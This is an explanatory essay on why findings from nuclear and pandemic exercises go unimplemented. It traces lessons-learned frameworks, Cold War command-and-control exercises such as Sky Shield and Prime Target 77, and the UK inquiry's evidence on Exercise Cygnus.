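# Why findings from nuclear and pandemic exercises go unimplemented

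## From an exercise finding to a working fix

In a nuclear exercise, officers and officials practise receiving warning of an attack and passing orders to the forces. In a pandemic exercise, health departments and local authorities work through the spread of a hypothetical disease. Observers note what went wrong, and someone writes a report with recommendations. Sometimes the changes follow, but in other cases the same weakness turns up in the next exercise or in a real emergency. This pattern is why the public inquiry into Covid-19 examined Exercise Cygnus, a British influenza exercise held in 2016.

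An exercise can expose a fault that then goes unfixed, largely because the exercise produces information, while a repair also takes a decision, money and staff time. The people who control those may not have attended the exercise.

### Exercises and their reports

The Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024), written for British public bodies, defines an exercise as a process for training, assessing, practising and improving an organisation's performance. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) provides the fullest vocabulary for the different kinds of exercise in its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020). The programme is still in use; a Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), invited public comment on its documentation.

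FEMA divides exercises into those that people talk through and those that they act out. Seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games belong to the first group. A seminar introduces participants to a plan, and a workshop produces something, often the plan itself. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scenario. A game has rules, and usually teams, and shows players the consequences of their decisions. The second group consists of drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises. A drill tests a single function, such as a call-out procedure. In a functional exercise, staff coordinate in real time while controllers simulate the movement of people and supplies, which actually move in a full-scale exercise.

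British practice also includes the stress test, which some organisations call a wargame. Players take turns, and a "red cell" plays the hazard or the adversary. Many British agencies usually choose the tabletop because it costs little and takes less time to prepare. The format limits what an exercise can find. Officials around a table can discover that two departments each expect the other to close the schools, but they would need a drill or a functional exercise to discover that the telephone line between the departments is dead. The same limit applies when testing whether a fix has worked.

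An after-action report is the written account, produced after an exercise, of what the exercise showed. In Britain it is called a post-exercise report, and the exercise planner assembles it and the exercise director signs it off. Each strength or weakness in the report is a finding. FEMA recommends that a finding contain a clear statement of the issue, a short analysis and the effect on the response. A corrective action is a specific change meant to remove a weakness. FEMA collects these actions in an improvement plan, which lists who is responsible for each and by when.

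### When a lesson counts as learned

People use "lessons learned" loosely, often for a newly written list, but military usage is stricter. *The NATO Lessons Learned Handbook* (NATO, 2022) starts from an observation, a short description of something that went worse or better than expected. The observation becomes a *lesson identified* once analysis has established the root cause, a recommended remedy and the authority that can order it. It becomes a *lesson learned* when the remedy has improved capability or performance, "confirmed by validation when necessary". Validation means checking that the remedy cured the original problem. NATO's *IBAN Performance Audit Report* (2017) found that, of 142 lessons identified, the alliance had recognised only 3 as learned.

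The UK Government's civil guidance from 2024, *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance*, borrows much of this. A lesson identified likewise needs evidence, a root cause and a proposed course of action. A lesson is "implemented", or learned, once the organisation has completed a planned process to address the problem and the process has been evaluated as successful. The guidance then adds a further stage, embedded learning, in which the new practice has lasted and staff still show it in exercises and real emergencies. NATO has no separate stage for this and treats writing the change into doctrine and procedures as part of the remedy. The extra stage is useful because staff move on and organisations return to old habits, so a remedy that passed its evaluation may be gone a few years later.

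Britain and NATO use the word "validate" differently. In the British scheme, it is an early step in which people who took part in the event check that the lesson is accurate before anyone drafts recommendations. A British official can therefore truthfully report having validated a lesson before anyone has changed anything. NATO warns of this difference in a footnote. NATO's sense is the relevant one for judging whether a fault has gone.

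NATO's definition also has a gap, because it requires testing only "when necessary". The authority in charge decides case by case how much testing a remedy needs, and an expert's opinion is often enough. The British definition is stricter about testing, but the British guidance is non-statutory and places no new obligation on anyone, whereas a directive requires NATO's military commands to run the lessons process.

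### Seven steps

The procedures used by NATO and the British and American authorities are not identical, but together they include seven steps for handling a finding. Someone must record the finding, analyse its cause, endorse it with the authority to do so, assign it an owner, and fund, carry out and validate the remedy.

The annexes to the UK Government's *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance* describe a case in which an organisation's warnings to the public come out late because few of its staff know how to get them cleared by senior people. Residents gather at the scene instead of avoiding it, and false information spreads on social media. Suppose an exercise exposes this fault. The mishaps below are hypothetical.

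Recording findings can be harder than it looks. Evaluators note where participants' actions differed from what the plan required. But participants may leave before anyone interviews them, or the report's drafter may write only that "communications could be improved", which doesn't identify anything to fix.

The next step is to find the cause. FEMA describes root cause analysis as a search for the most basic reason why an expected action did not happen. Slow press officers would be a symptom. In the British account of a similar delay, the causes were a clearance process that staff understood poorly and the organisation had documented inconsistently, and plans that made no provision for absent leaders. An organisation that stopped at the symptom might remind staff to work faster, and it could complete that corrective action without fixing the cause.

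Someone with authority over the people who must change has to endorse the finding. In NATO this can take two decisions. The headquarters that made the observation endorses the lesson, and the headquarters with the power to order a remedy then approves it or declines. A finding can fail at this stage because no one makes a decision on it, or because the manager who approves it has no power to change the senior leaders' clearance rules.

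The finding then needs an owner, the person or body answerable for the corrective action. The UK Government distinguishes the lesson owner, who spotted the problem, from the action owner, who must deal with it. FEMA has participants settle owners and deadlines at an after-action meeting. Where a problem crosses organisations, the British advice is to split the plan into parts and make clear who owns each one. When this step fails, it is often because a recommendation is addressed to "all partners", each of whom can reasonably expect another to begin.

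An owner without money or staff cannot carry out a remedy, so NATO wants leaders to commit resources when they approve it. Rewriting a clearance procedure takes few resources, but other remedies take more. The British annexes give 1 to 12 weeks for a simple change to a process or plan, 3 to 12 months for one that depends on something like a training schedule, and 12 to 24 months or more for a change across a whole system. A system-wide change can take longer than an annual budget covers, and the official who approved it sometimes leaves before it is finished.

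Plans stall when the remedy has to be carried out. FEMA asks organisations to track every corrective action and report on it until it is complete. In the running case, a new procedure might stay in draft, or the night shift might never see it. The common pitfalls NATO lists are too few staff, too little training, roundabout business processes and poorly written observations.

The last step is to validate the fix. Under the British recommendation for the clearance problem, the organisation would practise the new procedure in small tabletop exercises and then hand it to its exercise team for testing in the larger annual programme. The Cabinet Office also lists checking earlier fixes as one reason to evaluate an exercise. A failure at this step is easy to miss, because if nobody runs the test, or the next scenario never requires an urgent public warning, people may take a quiet year as proof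 that the fix works.

NATO expects staff to return a finding to an earlier step when, for example, the analysis missed the cause or validation shows that the remedy did not work. In 2022, though, local managers could not send a lesson back in NATO's tracking software without help from the central team.

### What seven steps do to the odds

The illustrative calculation below starts with 100 findings and assumes that each has the same chance of passing every step, whatever happened at the other steps.

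| Step | Findings left if each step succeeds 90% of the time | Findings left if each step succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 90 | 80 |
| Cause analysed | 81 | 64 |
| Endorsed | 73 | 51 |
| Given an owner | 66 | 41 |
| Funded | 59 | 33 |
| Carried out | 53 | 26 |
| Validated | 48 | 21 |

The last row shows 0.9 to the seventh power, or 48%, and 0.8 to the seventh power, or 21%. To turn 90 of the 100 findings into lessons learned, an organisation would need a success rate of about 98.5% at every step.

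This reasoning comes from the study of public policy. In their 1973 book *Implementation*, Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky examined a troubled federal programme in Oakland, California. According to Contemporary Thinkers' summary of the book, they treated each required clearance as a chance to fail and calculated that the probability of success falls sharply as the number of clearances grows, even in near-ideal conditions.

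Treating the steps as independent is a simplification, because real steps affect one another. A minister who endorses a finding can also name an owner and find the money. Suppose that half the findings have a patron like this and pass every step, while the other half pass each step 80% of the time. The overall pass rate at the first step is still 90%, but 60 findings become lessons learned instead of 48. Second attempts make a larger difference. If the organisation can retry each failed step once, at the same odds, the total rises from 48 to 93 with a 90% pass rate, and from 21 to 75 with an 80% pass rate. In *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, Bowen (1982) revised the original model along these lines, using conditional and additive probabilities. The results were markedly more optimistic, and the paper included advice for officials, including to persist and to package several clearances together.

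Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, made the more basic objection that the probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fitted only one special case of how policies get carried out. This applies to the table too. Its totals of 48 and 21 show that a process can lose half its findings or more without any single step looking especially bad, but they don't estimate what any government achieves. A low total also doesn't show which steps are failing. Six steps at 95% and one at 30% would leave 22 findings, almost the same as seven steps at 80%, but would call for quite a different response.

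### Four meanings of "unimplemented"

Calling a finding unimplemented can mean that someone rejected it, nobody was assigned to act on it, the work is unfinished, or an official closed it on paper without validation.

Rejecting a lesson can be reasonable. An apparent fault may come from the exercise's artificial scenario rather than from the plan. A remedy may cost more than the harm it would prevent, or other work may already cover the problem. The UK Government suggests scoring each lesson by how likely the problem is to recur and how much damage it would do, which puts rare, minor problems in the lowest priority group. A recorded reason distinguishes a decision not to act from neglect. NATO "notes" a lesson that it declines to act on and tells the originating headquarters why. The British register has a "No Action" status, and the guidance provides for recording the rationale beside it.

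If a finding was never assigned to anyone, there may be no decision to look up, because nobody rejected it. The UK Government suggests a "pending" status for lessons that reviewers have considered but not prioritised for now. This is sensible for a few months, but without a review date a finding could stay pending for years.

Unfinished work differs from the other cases because it has an owner and usually a plan. Whether it is late depends on the age of the finding and how long the fix should take. After a year, an incomplete system-wide change may be on schedule, but a contact list that still needs correcting is plainly late.

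Closure on paper is the hardest outcome to detect. An official can close a finding, meaning decide that it needs no more work, once its owner has issued the new procedure or bought the equipment, even if no one has tried it under pressure. In a tracking register, the entry may look like a lesson learned. An auditor who counts closed entries will therefore tend to report a higher success rate than one who asks to see the test results.

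## Cold War exercises in the declassified record

The US government has declassified results from several Cold War nuclear exercises and some of the official correspondence that followed. With these records, a reader can trace a few findings over years and sometimes see at which of the seven steps they stopped.

### What the system had to do

In 1975 a team at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, completed a top secret official history of how the United States controlled its nuclear forces. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) listed five functions of command and control. The system had to keep an up-to-date account of forces and weapons; detect an attack as early as possible, assess it, and warn the country's leaders and forces; carry launch orders and keep contact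 with the forces after launch; establish what the strikes had achieved and what was left to strike with; and keep doing all this during and after a nuclear attack on the United States.

*The Air Force and the Worldwide Military Command and Control System* (Sturm, 1966), an internal Air Force history, describes US command and control in the late 1950s. In an attack, the President might have reached an underground shelter, and the main air defence and bomber headquarters might have survived, but with communications wrecked they would probably have lost contact with the fighting forces. The country's leaders might not have learned the outcome of the battle for hours or days, and nobody had settled how they would answer an enemy request for a ceasefire.

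Twenty years later, the problem of keeping a decision-maker alive was still unsolved. In 1978 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that a President caught in Washington could command the forces until the attack killed him or try to escape, but could not do both. William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains government documents, reported this in *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* (2012), his introduction to a secret history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

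### Sky Shield

The Sky Shield exercises tested detection and interception with real aircraft. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, ran three of them: six hours on 10 September 1960, twelve hours on 14 and 15 October 1961, and five and a half hours on 2 September 1962. Each time the authorities grounded civilian flights. In the first two, American bombers simulated a Soviet attack, joined in 1961 by eight British Vulcans. Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test* reports that the 1960 exercise set 310 bombers against some 360 interceptors, which took off 1,129 times. Nobody carried live ammunition, and missile crews simulated their shots.

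Nearly half of the low-flying bombers escaped detection. Of the aircraft that radar detected, 40% then evaded tracking by changing their altitude or the size or shape of their formation. If that rate held at low altitude, NORAD would have kept track of only about three low-flying bombers in ten. NORAD concluded that the defenders would have intercepted no more than a quarter of a real Soviet force. *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961*, a history page by the Air National Guard's 142nd Wing, gives a figure of about 25% for the 1961 exercise.

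The new computers were also a disappointment. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), which combined reports from many radars, tracked less than a third of the mileage flown within radar coverage. NORAD had prepared for sophisticated electronic jamming, but the bombers also used a simple method, dropping clouds of metal-coated filaments called chaff. The chaff disrupted SAGE so badly that operators had to go back to tracking by hand.

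These figures are an uncertain guide to a real attack. NORAD's commander, General Laurence Kuter, said that flight safety rules and the absence of simulated nuclear damage had distorted many of the results. Some bomber crews flew lower than their orders allowed, which made the defenders' task harder than planned. But a real enemy would have been bombing the defenders. NORAD also counted anything below 5,000 feet as low, and acknowledged that a real enemy would fly lower still, where radar was weakest.

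NORAD presented a full report to the Joint Chiefs, and most of it stayed secret until 1997. The finding therefore reached people with authority, but their response is much harder to trace. NORAD planned a fourth Sky Shield for 1963, but the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the bombers, objected that smaller regional exercises gave better and cheaper training. A quarterly series called Top Rung replaced it in fiscal year 1964. The change may have made sense for training, but it removed the only full-scale test that could have validated a continent-wide remedy. Smithsonian magazine gives no date for any repair of the low-altitude gap, so the time to a fix is unknown.

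The attackers seem to have made more use of the exercises than the defenders. Johnson (2025), in *Operation Sky Shield*, credits the exercises with pushing SAC towards low-altitude flights by single aircraft, passive jamming of radar and structural changes to its bombers. Evidence against high-altitude formations was already growing, so Sky Shield was probably one influence among several. SAC also had an easier task than NORAD because it owned the bombers and wrote the tactics, whereas air defence depended on two countries, several armed services and the civil aviation authorities.

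The 1962 exercise was instead a rehearsal for clearing civilian aircraft from the sky. The Air Force launched 319 light jets from unannounced places, and controllers had them all on the ground within 49 minutes in Canada and 72 minutes in the United States. That was fast enough for an attack by bombers, for which the Air Force expected several hours of warning, but too slow for an intercontinental missile, which would have arrived in about half an hour.

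### High Heels

High Heels was a recurring command post exercise, in which headquarters staffs work through a war without moving forces. It resembles what FEMA now calls a functional exercise. *JCS Exercise* (Behr, 1969), a memorandum to national security adviser Henry Kissinger, described the version planned for 15 to 23 October 1969. Staff from the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies would work through rising tension, the start of a general nuclear war and the operations that followed, with most emphasis on the last. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Brief of a Significant Military Exercise* gives the aim as practising the reporting and procedures needed to carry out the general war plans.

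President Nixon was not going to take part in the exercise. A "response cell" under General Lincoln would issue his orders, and the Secretaries of State and Defense would meet the Joint Chiefs at least once. Such an exercise can show whether headquarters pass on an order correctly, but not whether a real President would receive a clear warning and decide in time. The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel raised that doubt in a study the following year. It thought it possible that no President could be sure an attack was under way until someone had confirmed nuclear explosions.

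Behr expected to attend a preliminary and a final critique, so the planners had at least arranged to record findings. But the memorandum and the brief both predate the exercise, so neither can supply a failure rate or a corrective action. On 11 October a Pentagon memorandum, *Concept Plan to Physically Test US Military Readiness*, asked the Joint Staff's director of operations to consider cancelling High Heels because of the demands of a secret worldwide readiness test. High Heels 69 therefore can't be used as evidence of whether exercise findings were implemented.

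Later exercise planners still faced the difficulty Kuter had described. Stanford Research Institute's *Assessment of WWMCCS Performance in a Post-Nuclear Attack Environment* (1975) estimated which command links would survive an attack, partly so the Joint Chiefs' exercise controllers could simulate the damage more realistically.

### Prime Target 77

The World Wide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS) comprised the people, equipment, communications and procedures through which the President and the Secretary of Defense were to receive warning and direct military forces. Its computers had accumulated piecemeal. During the 1960s there were 158 different computer systems at 81 locations, according to *Problems Associated With the Worldwide Military Command and Control System* (1979), a report by Congress's audit body, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability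 Office). In October 1971 the Pentagon bought a standard set of Honeywell machines, then began to link some of them in a prototype network.

The military tested the prototype at six sites from 1 to 16 March 1977 in an exercise called Prime Target 77. GAO's *The World Wide Military Command And Control System* (1980) reported that at four of the sites an average of 62% of attempts to use the network ended in an "abnormal termination", meaning that a hardware or software failure stopped the user's work.

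The Defense Department objected that this left out the successes. Users at the four sites had succeeded in 707 of 772 attempts to log on, or 92%. GAO accepted the extra data and recalculated abnormal terminations as a share of the sessions that had actually begun, which raised the rate to 67%. In the same two weeks, users nearly always got in, but the system then cut them off about two times in three. The department reasonably pointed out that a user might work for hours and complete hundreds of transactions before a failure, so a count of broken sessions doesn't measure how much work got done. In a nuclear crisis, though, the timing of a break could matter a great deal.

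The exercise told the network's managers little that they didn't already know. GAO assembled a chronology from the Pentagon's own papers:

- In September 1973 the test director alerted managers at the Defense Communications Agency, which was developing the network, that it might fail.
- In September 1974 someone urged the managers to plan for network failures in advance. They apparently prepared no such plan.
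- In January 1975 engineers estimated a failure rate of 50% in the first full integration test. The agency apparently took no action on their report.
- In March 1976 the network was failing about every 35 minutes.
- In the summer of 1976 staff practised a demonstration for roughly two weeks and could not complete it once.

On 18 July 1977, four months after Prime Target, the Joint Chiefs approved an operational version of the network, the WWMCCS Intercomputer Network, for wider use. GAO had suggested that they did so before they knew how unreliable the prototype, PWIN, was. The department replied that "PWIN's reliability was known" and that the Joint Chiefs had gone ahead despite the limitations. So the finding had been recorded and passed up to the Joint Chiefs, who accepted the fault because users valued the network and officials expected to improve it through use.

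The approval had some basis. The Military Airlift Command produced preliminary movement tables during a Joint Chiefs exercise, which no one had done before, and credited the network's speed. But approval came before anyone had settled how to remove the fault. In December 1977 the Defense Communications Agency was still listing causes, including untested software changes, power failures, untrained repair staff, a shortage of spare parts and a network layout chosen for low cost.

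### The 1979 audit and the Pentagon's reply

GAO's *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (December 1979) covered the whole computing programme. GAO argued that after about $1 billion of spending, the computers still didn't meet commanders' needs, particularly in a crisis. The Honeywell machines handled jobs in batches, one after another, but a commander in a crisis asks unexpected questions and needs quick answers. Management was so fragmented that no individual or organisation was responsible for the programme's budget, funding and direction. GAO recommended that Congress consider withholding money.

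The department's comments arrived too late for that report, so GAO published them with its own response in June 1980. Apart from some observations about management, the department rejected the main conclusions. It said that the network was "a major success", that the prototype had only ever been an experiment, and that the auditors had picked the earliest and worst of three exercises. It also argued that replacing everything at once would cost too much and probably wasn't technically possible, and that a funding freeze would delay the improvements GAO wanted.

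To show progress, the department reported that the network had later been available 95.5% of the time in November 1978, during the crisis that followed the mass deaths at Jonestown in Guyana, and 93.5% of the time in a March 1979 exercise. GAO answered that availability was the wrong measure because it covers only the share of time the equipment can be used, while reliability also depends on whether users can complete a task with it. During the Guyana crisis, a power cut disconnected the Joint Chiefs' crisis team from a teleconference. The computer still listed the team as signed on and would not let it sign on again, and the team was out of contact for more than an hour.

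GAO also multiplied probabilities, as the previous section did for findings, to illustrate how a network of reliable parts can be unreliable. If six sites in series have seven components each, and every component works 99% of the time, the whole chain works only 66% of the time.

The department's own survey weakened its position most. In the summer and autumn of 1979 its engineers conducted 272 interviews with people who used the computers, and reported to Congress that support in a fast-moving crisis was neither adequate nor responsive. But the survey didn't entirely support GAO either. The engineers thought late, inaccurate and incomplete data from the forces were a more basic problem than the machines. Air Force auditors had found in 1978 that 47% of the units they examined reported their combat readiness incorrectly, and new computers would not have corrected those errors.

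The department and GAO disagreed partly because the goals were vague. Pearson (2000), in *The World Wide Military Command and Control System*, argues that words such as "reliable" and "survivable" became official goals without agreement on what the system had to do, for whom and under what conditions. Without that agreement, the department could declare a success and GAO a failure from much the same evidence, and no test could have settled whether the fault had been fixed.

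The department promised a modernisation plan, with the main decisions due in December 1981. In October 1981, more than four years after Prime Target and eight after the first warning, GAO reviewed the effort again in *The World Wide Military Command And Control Information System* and judged it far too slow and unlikely to meet its goals.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a Soviet missile attack appeared on live warning displays as if the attack were real. On 3 and 6 June 1980, a faulty computer chip at NORAD generated false reports of incoming missiles. In each case, officers checked the satellites and radars and found no attack.

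NORAD made the immediate repairs within months, much faster than anything that followed Prime Target. It moved its software testing off the live system and added error checks to its warning messages. However, progress on the deeper problems was as slow as on those in the exercise record. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), published eighteen months after the first false alarm, recommended that the Secretary of Defense support a reliable electricity supply for the computers inside Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's underground headquarters, and plans to replace those computers. It also recommended exempting NORAD from the rule that it use standard WWMCCS machines. More than ten years earlier, NORAD's commander had been writing to the head of the Air Force about the need for an interactive computer, over a year before the Pentagon bought the WWMCCS machines in 1971.

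GAO now lists all four of its 1981 recommendations as "Closed" but doesn't describe what the department did. As with the closures in the previous section, this status doesn't show that anyone tested a remedy.

Whether a weakness was fixed did not depend only on whether it had caused a real failure. The false alarms worried people more than a table of failed log-ons could, but the quick repairs were also small, and NORAD could make them itself. SAC made a comparable fix without any real failure. According to Sturm, it had been experimenting since the autumn of 1958 with ways of passing launch orders if its ground command posts were destroyed. From July 1960 it kept an aircraft with special communications equipment on alert in Nebraska, and over the next six months it launched the plane about 40 times without warning. The crews successfully relayed messages from Washington to the bomber and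 missile forces. The Air Force approved a permanent airborne command post on 1 February 1961, and it was flying two days later. The process took about two and a half years, with one command noticing the weakness, owning the aircraft and testing the remedy.

### Which weaknesses came from exercises

Most of the best-known statements about American vulnerability come from secret studies rather than exercises, though popular accounts often confuse the two. In 1960 the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group called command and control "fragmented, inelastic, fragile, and highly vulnerable to a surprise nuclear attack". In 1971 it reported that a small part of the Soviet arsenal could disable WWMCCS. Burr quotes both, along with the conclusions of 1970 and 1978 about the President, which also did not come from exercises.

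An exercise records what people and equipment did on a particular day, but it cannot test which telephones in Washington would still work after a nuclear explosion. Analysts can estimate the effects of the explosion and of the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics, but their estimates depend on assumptions about the attack.

| Weakness | How it came to light | What followed |
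|---|---|---|
| Radar missed low-flying bombers | Exercises: Sky Shield, 1960–62 | Smaller exercises from fiscal year 1964; date of any repair unknown |
| Computer network cut users off | Technical tests from 1973; exercise: Prime Target, 1977 | Replacement still in planning in October 1981, over 4 years after the exercise |
| Underground backup for the Pentagon had no permanent battle staff | Air Force staff argument from 1952 | Rotating battle staffs from October 1961, about 9 years later |
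| SAC's ground command posts might not survive | SAC's own experiments from 1958 | Permanent airborne post in February 1961, about 2½ years later |
| President and national command links might not survive | Studies of 1960, 1970, 1971 and 1978 | Order for an airborne national command post by March 1962; serious weaknesses remained in 1981, about 21 years after the first study |
| False warnings of missile attack | Real failures, 1979 and 1980 | Immediate causes fixed in months; recommendations on deeper causes in May 1981 |

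The table offers little evidence that exercise findings fared worse than other findings. Even the studies, which went to very senior readers, had to be repeated for two decades. Some of the remedies also brought new problems. The Joint Chiefs approved the airborne national command post in 1961 because fixed headquarters were so exposed, but a later SAC study found that the aircraft was vulnerable to electromagnetic pulse.

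### Was the delay reasonable?

Leaving some of these weaknesses unfixed was probably reasonable. Wainstein and colleagues describe the systems of the late 1950s as technological gambles, often near the limit of what engineers could build, with rapidly rising costs and late deliveries. Defences against bombers also became a worse investment once the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957. In March 1960 the Pentagon rejected a plan to put SAGE centres underground because it was expensive and officials doubted the bunkers would survive an attack. The same reasoning would have counted against an expensive network of low-altitude radars after Sky Shield, although this is an inference that no recorded decision confirms.

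WWMCCS users also needed a network that could safely hold information at several levels of secrecy and show each user only what that user was cleared to see. In 1979, GAO, Honeywell and the Pentagon agreed that no one had a certified system of this kind.

In peacetime, the basic communication links worked well. Commanders Digest (1974), a military periodical, reported that a global alert order in October 1973 reached all the major commands in under three minutes. GAO found in 1979 that the Navy could communicate with its missile submarines nearly 100% of the time. The doubts were about what would happen under attack. Burr raises the possibility that American planners overestimated the Soviet ability to carry out such an attack, which would mean that waiting was less dangerous than it looked.

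Presidents Carter and Reagan eventually funded a large modernisation of command, control and communications. Carter added $1.3 billion, which brought new spending for fiscal year 1982 to $11.2 billion, and the Reagan administration's programme for 1983 exceeded $14.7 billion. Early-warning satellites had already improved, from detecting about 60% of missile launches in 1978 to 96% in 1980. Burr says the two presidents were responding to the alarming studies, so the spending is weak evidence that exercises led to action. He also leaves open how well the new programmes worked.

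Technical difficulty doesn't explain the failures that were cheaper to fix, though. The Air Force argued from 1952 that the Pentagon's underground backup, about 50 miles away, needed people on duty who could take over if officials from Washington never arrived. The Joint Chiefs agreed in October 1960. Posting officers to a bunker required no new technology, and neither did stocking spare parts, training repair staff or planning for network failures.

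The argument about computers is also weaker than it first appears. Honeywell maintained that the original specification for interactive data handling had exceeded the technology of 1970. GAO replied that suitable computers had been on sale since the 1960s, from Honeywell among others, and that it had warned the Pentagon about the software almost ten months before the purchase. The company that supplied NORAD's electricity had spent $60,000 to protect its own billing computer against thunderstorms, which it regarded as "cheap insurance", but the military had no uniform standard for power at its WWMCCS sites.

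### What the surviving papers leave out

The record of these exercises is incomplete, and the losses began early. NORAD cancelled an exercise called Sky Hawk days before it was due to take place in September 1959, and the organisers advised would-be participants to destroy all their records. Sky Shield replaced it, and in 1997 the government released most, but not all, of the results. The Pentagon first released the Joint Chiefs' history with massive cuts, and the fuller version that Burr published still lacks its annexes. Censors removed many pages from the Stanford Research Institute's study of surviving communications, including much of its description of the systems and their performance.

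Even officials entitled to request information were sometimes refused it. GAO said it had obtained complete access to only 66% of the information it considered pertinent to its 1979 audit. The Joint Chiefs replied that they had denied only 21 of the 112 documents requested from them and considered 10 of those 21 requests satisfied in other ways. In one especially unfortunate refusal, the Defense Communications Agency withheld a study of how to fix the network's reliability problems because it was still a draft, and GAO could not establish whether the agency had solved the problems.

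Gaps like this make repairs harder to trace than faults. A serious failure produces memoranda, briefings and perhaps an audit, but replacing a part or rewriting a procedure may leave almost no record. A remedy can also stay secret longer than the weakness it removed, because an enemy could still exploit the details. The repair dates for Sky Shield might therefore be missing because no repairs were made, or because the paperwork was lost or remains classified.

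The papers are much better evidence of who knew what, and when. They show that the Joint Chiefs approved the computer network after Prime Target had exposed its faults, and the department's reply confirms that the Chiefs knew about them. Nobody can calculate from the papers what share of its exercise findings the Pentagon fixed, since auditors, historians and people filing information requests brought these cases to light, often because something had gone wrong.

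## The UK inquiry's evidence on Exercises Cygnus and Alice

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry can compel people to hand over documents and testify under oath, whereas Congress's auditors had to ask the Pentagon for documents and sometimes didn't get them. The inquiry's chair is Heather Hallett, a former Court of Appeal judge. Its first hearings, in June and July 2023, dealt with how well Britain had prepared for a pandemic. Hallett (2024) reported in *Module 1* that her team had disclosed more than 18,000 documents to the parties, obtained over 200 witness statements and called 68 witnesses. The inquiry has also published many of the documents, including minutes that officials had marked as sensitive.

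Readers can use these papers to trace a finding from the exercise to the ministers who discussed it, and then to a work plan and progress reports. One weakness of the record is that witnesses were explaining their own decisions after a disaster. Another is that the inquiry examined these exercises because a pandemic followed them, so they can't show how often exercise findings go unimplemented in general.

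### What Cygnus tested and found

Exercise Cygnus took place from 18 to 20 October 2016. Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, ran it for the health department. Planning had begun in 2014, but the response to Ebola in West Africa delayed the exercise. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the NHS, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which are partnerships of councils, emergency services and other local bodies.

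Like High Heels, Cygnus was a command post exercise. Participants worked from their usual offices as far as possible, and the exercise led up to four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. Senior politicians played their own parts, unlike Nixon in 1969, and the Health Secretary and the Minister for the Cabinet Office each chaired a meeting. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The government had ordered a vaccine that was not yet available.

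The central conclusion of Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) was that Britain's command structures were a sound basis for a response, but that its plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The agency grouped 22 detailed lessons under four broader learning outcomes:

- The government needed a single account of how the whole response would work and who would do what.
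- It should consider temporary changes to the law that would help hospitals and other essential services to cope.
- It needed to understand better how the public would react to a severe pandemic.
- It needed to be able to move extra people and resources into hospitals, social care and the management of the dead, and in some areas it couldn't.

Some organisations had no plan, and others had plans so new that staff had not trained on them. Local bodies often relied on people who remembered the swine flu pandemic of 2009, and those people were leaving. The NHS proposed to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could support them. Participants considered population-based triage, which would ration hospital treatment by a patient's chance of benefiting from it, but had no strategy for explaining this to the public. One regional office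 of Public Health England told the simulated media that the country was "well prepared" for the fictional "swan flu".

Some lessons were clearer than others about who should act. One put NHS England, which runs the health service in England, in charge of planning for a surge of patients. Another was for "all organisations" to examine staff absence, and a third was for seven departments to work together on excess deaths. Public Health England suggested that the appropriate organisations review the lessons, which it did not present as agreed policy, and decide whether to do anything more.

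### What ministers heard

On 21 February 2017 the Prime Minister, Theresa May, chaired a meeting of the ministerial subcommittee responsible for civil emergencies. Ministers worked from slides and a background paper because Public Health England did not issue its final report on Exercise Cygnus until 13 July, nearly nine months after the exercise.

Hallett criticises the meeting because nobody there referred to the central conclusion. The National Security Council's *Minutes of a Meeting* (2017) support this, although ministers did hear plenty of bad news. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, told them that the exercise had found "shortcomings in response planning". She presented a graph showing that demand could overwhelm health and social care by the fifth week. The full planning assumption was about 750,000 excess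 deaths. The government expected local planners to be able to manage about 40% of that number, but some could not.

The Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told colleagues that the NHS was extremely good at responding to emergencies and drew three lessons from Cygnus. Ministers should leave clinical decisions to local doctors, the government should draft a pandemic flu bill, and the country should be able to manage more deaths. These lessons were narrower than the finding that plans, policies and capability as a whole were insufficient. Ministers then supported a programme of separate projects. If someone had read that finding aloud, they might still have supported the same programme, but they would have had a standard for judging whether the projects were enough.

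The discussion went beyond the scope of the exercise. Ministers heard that closing schools could prevent the deaths of up to 6,000 children but would take parents away from work. They considered whether people outside essential services should stay at home to slow the spread of the virus. They also wanted planners to use detailed scenarios for different kinds of pandemic. The National Security Council assigned formal actions to the health department and the Cabinet Office, including the flu bill, work on excess deaths and a study of which "more radical measures to control transmission" might be effective.

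### The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board

In March 2017 the government set up the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, with one chair from each of the two departments. Its work plan, from April, covered hospital care, adult social care, excess deaths, staff absence in critical industries, the draft bill, communications and work with the local forums.

Hallett points to three matters from the February meeting that the plan left out: keeping non-essential workers at home, planning for different scenarios, and the more radical measures against transmission. Ministers had raised the first two in discussion, but the third was a formal, recorded action. Ministers had endorsed it and two departments were responsible for it, yet within about two months it was left out. Officials fell behind only later, so delays could not have caused the omission.

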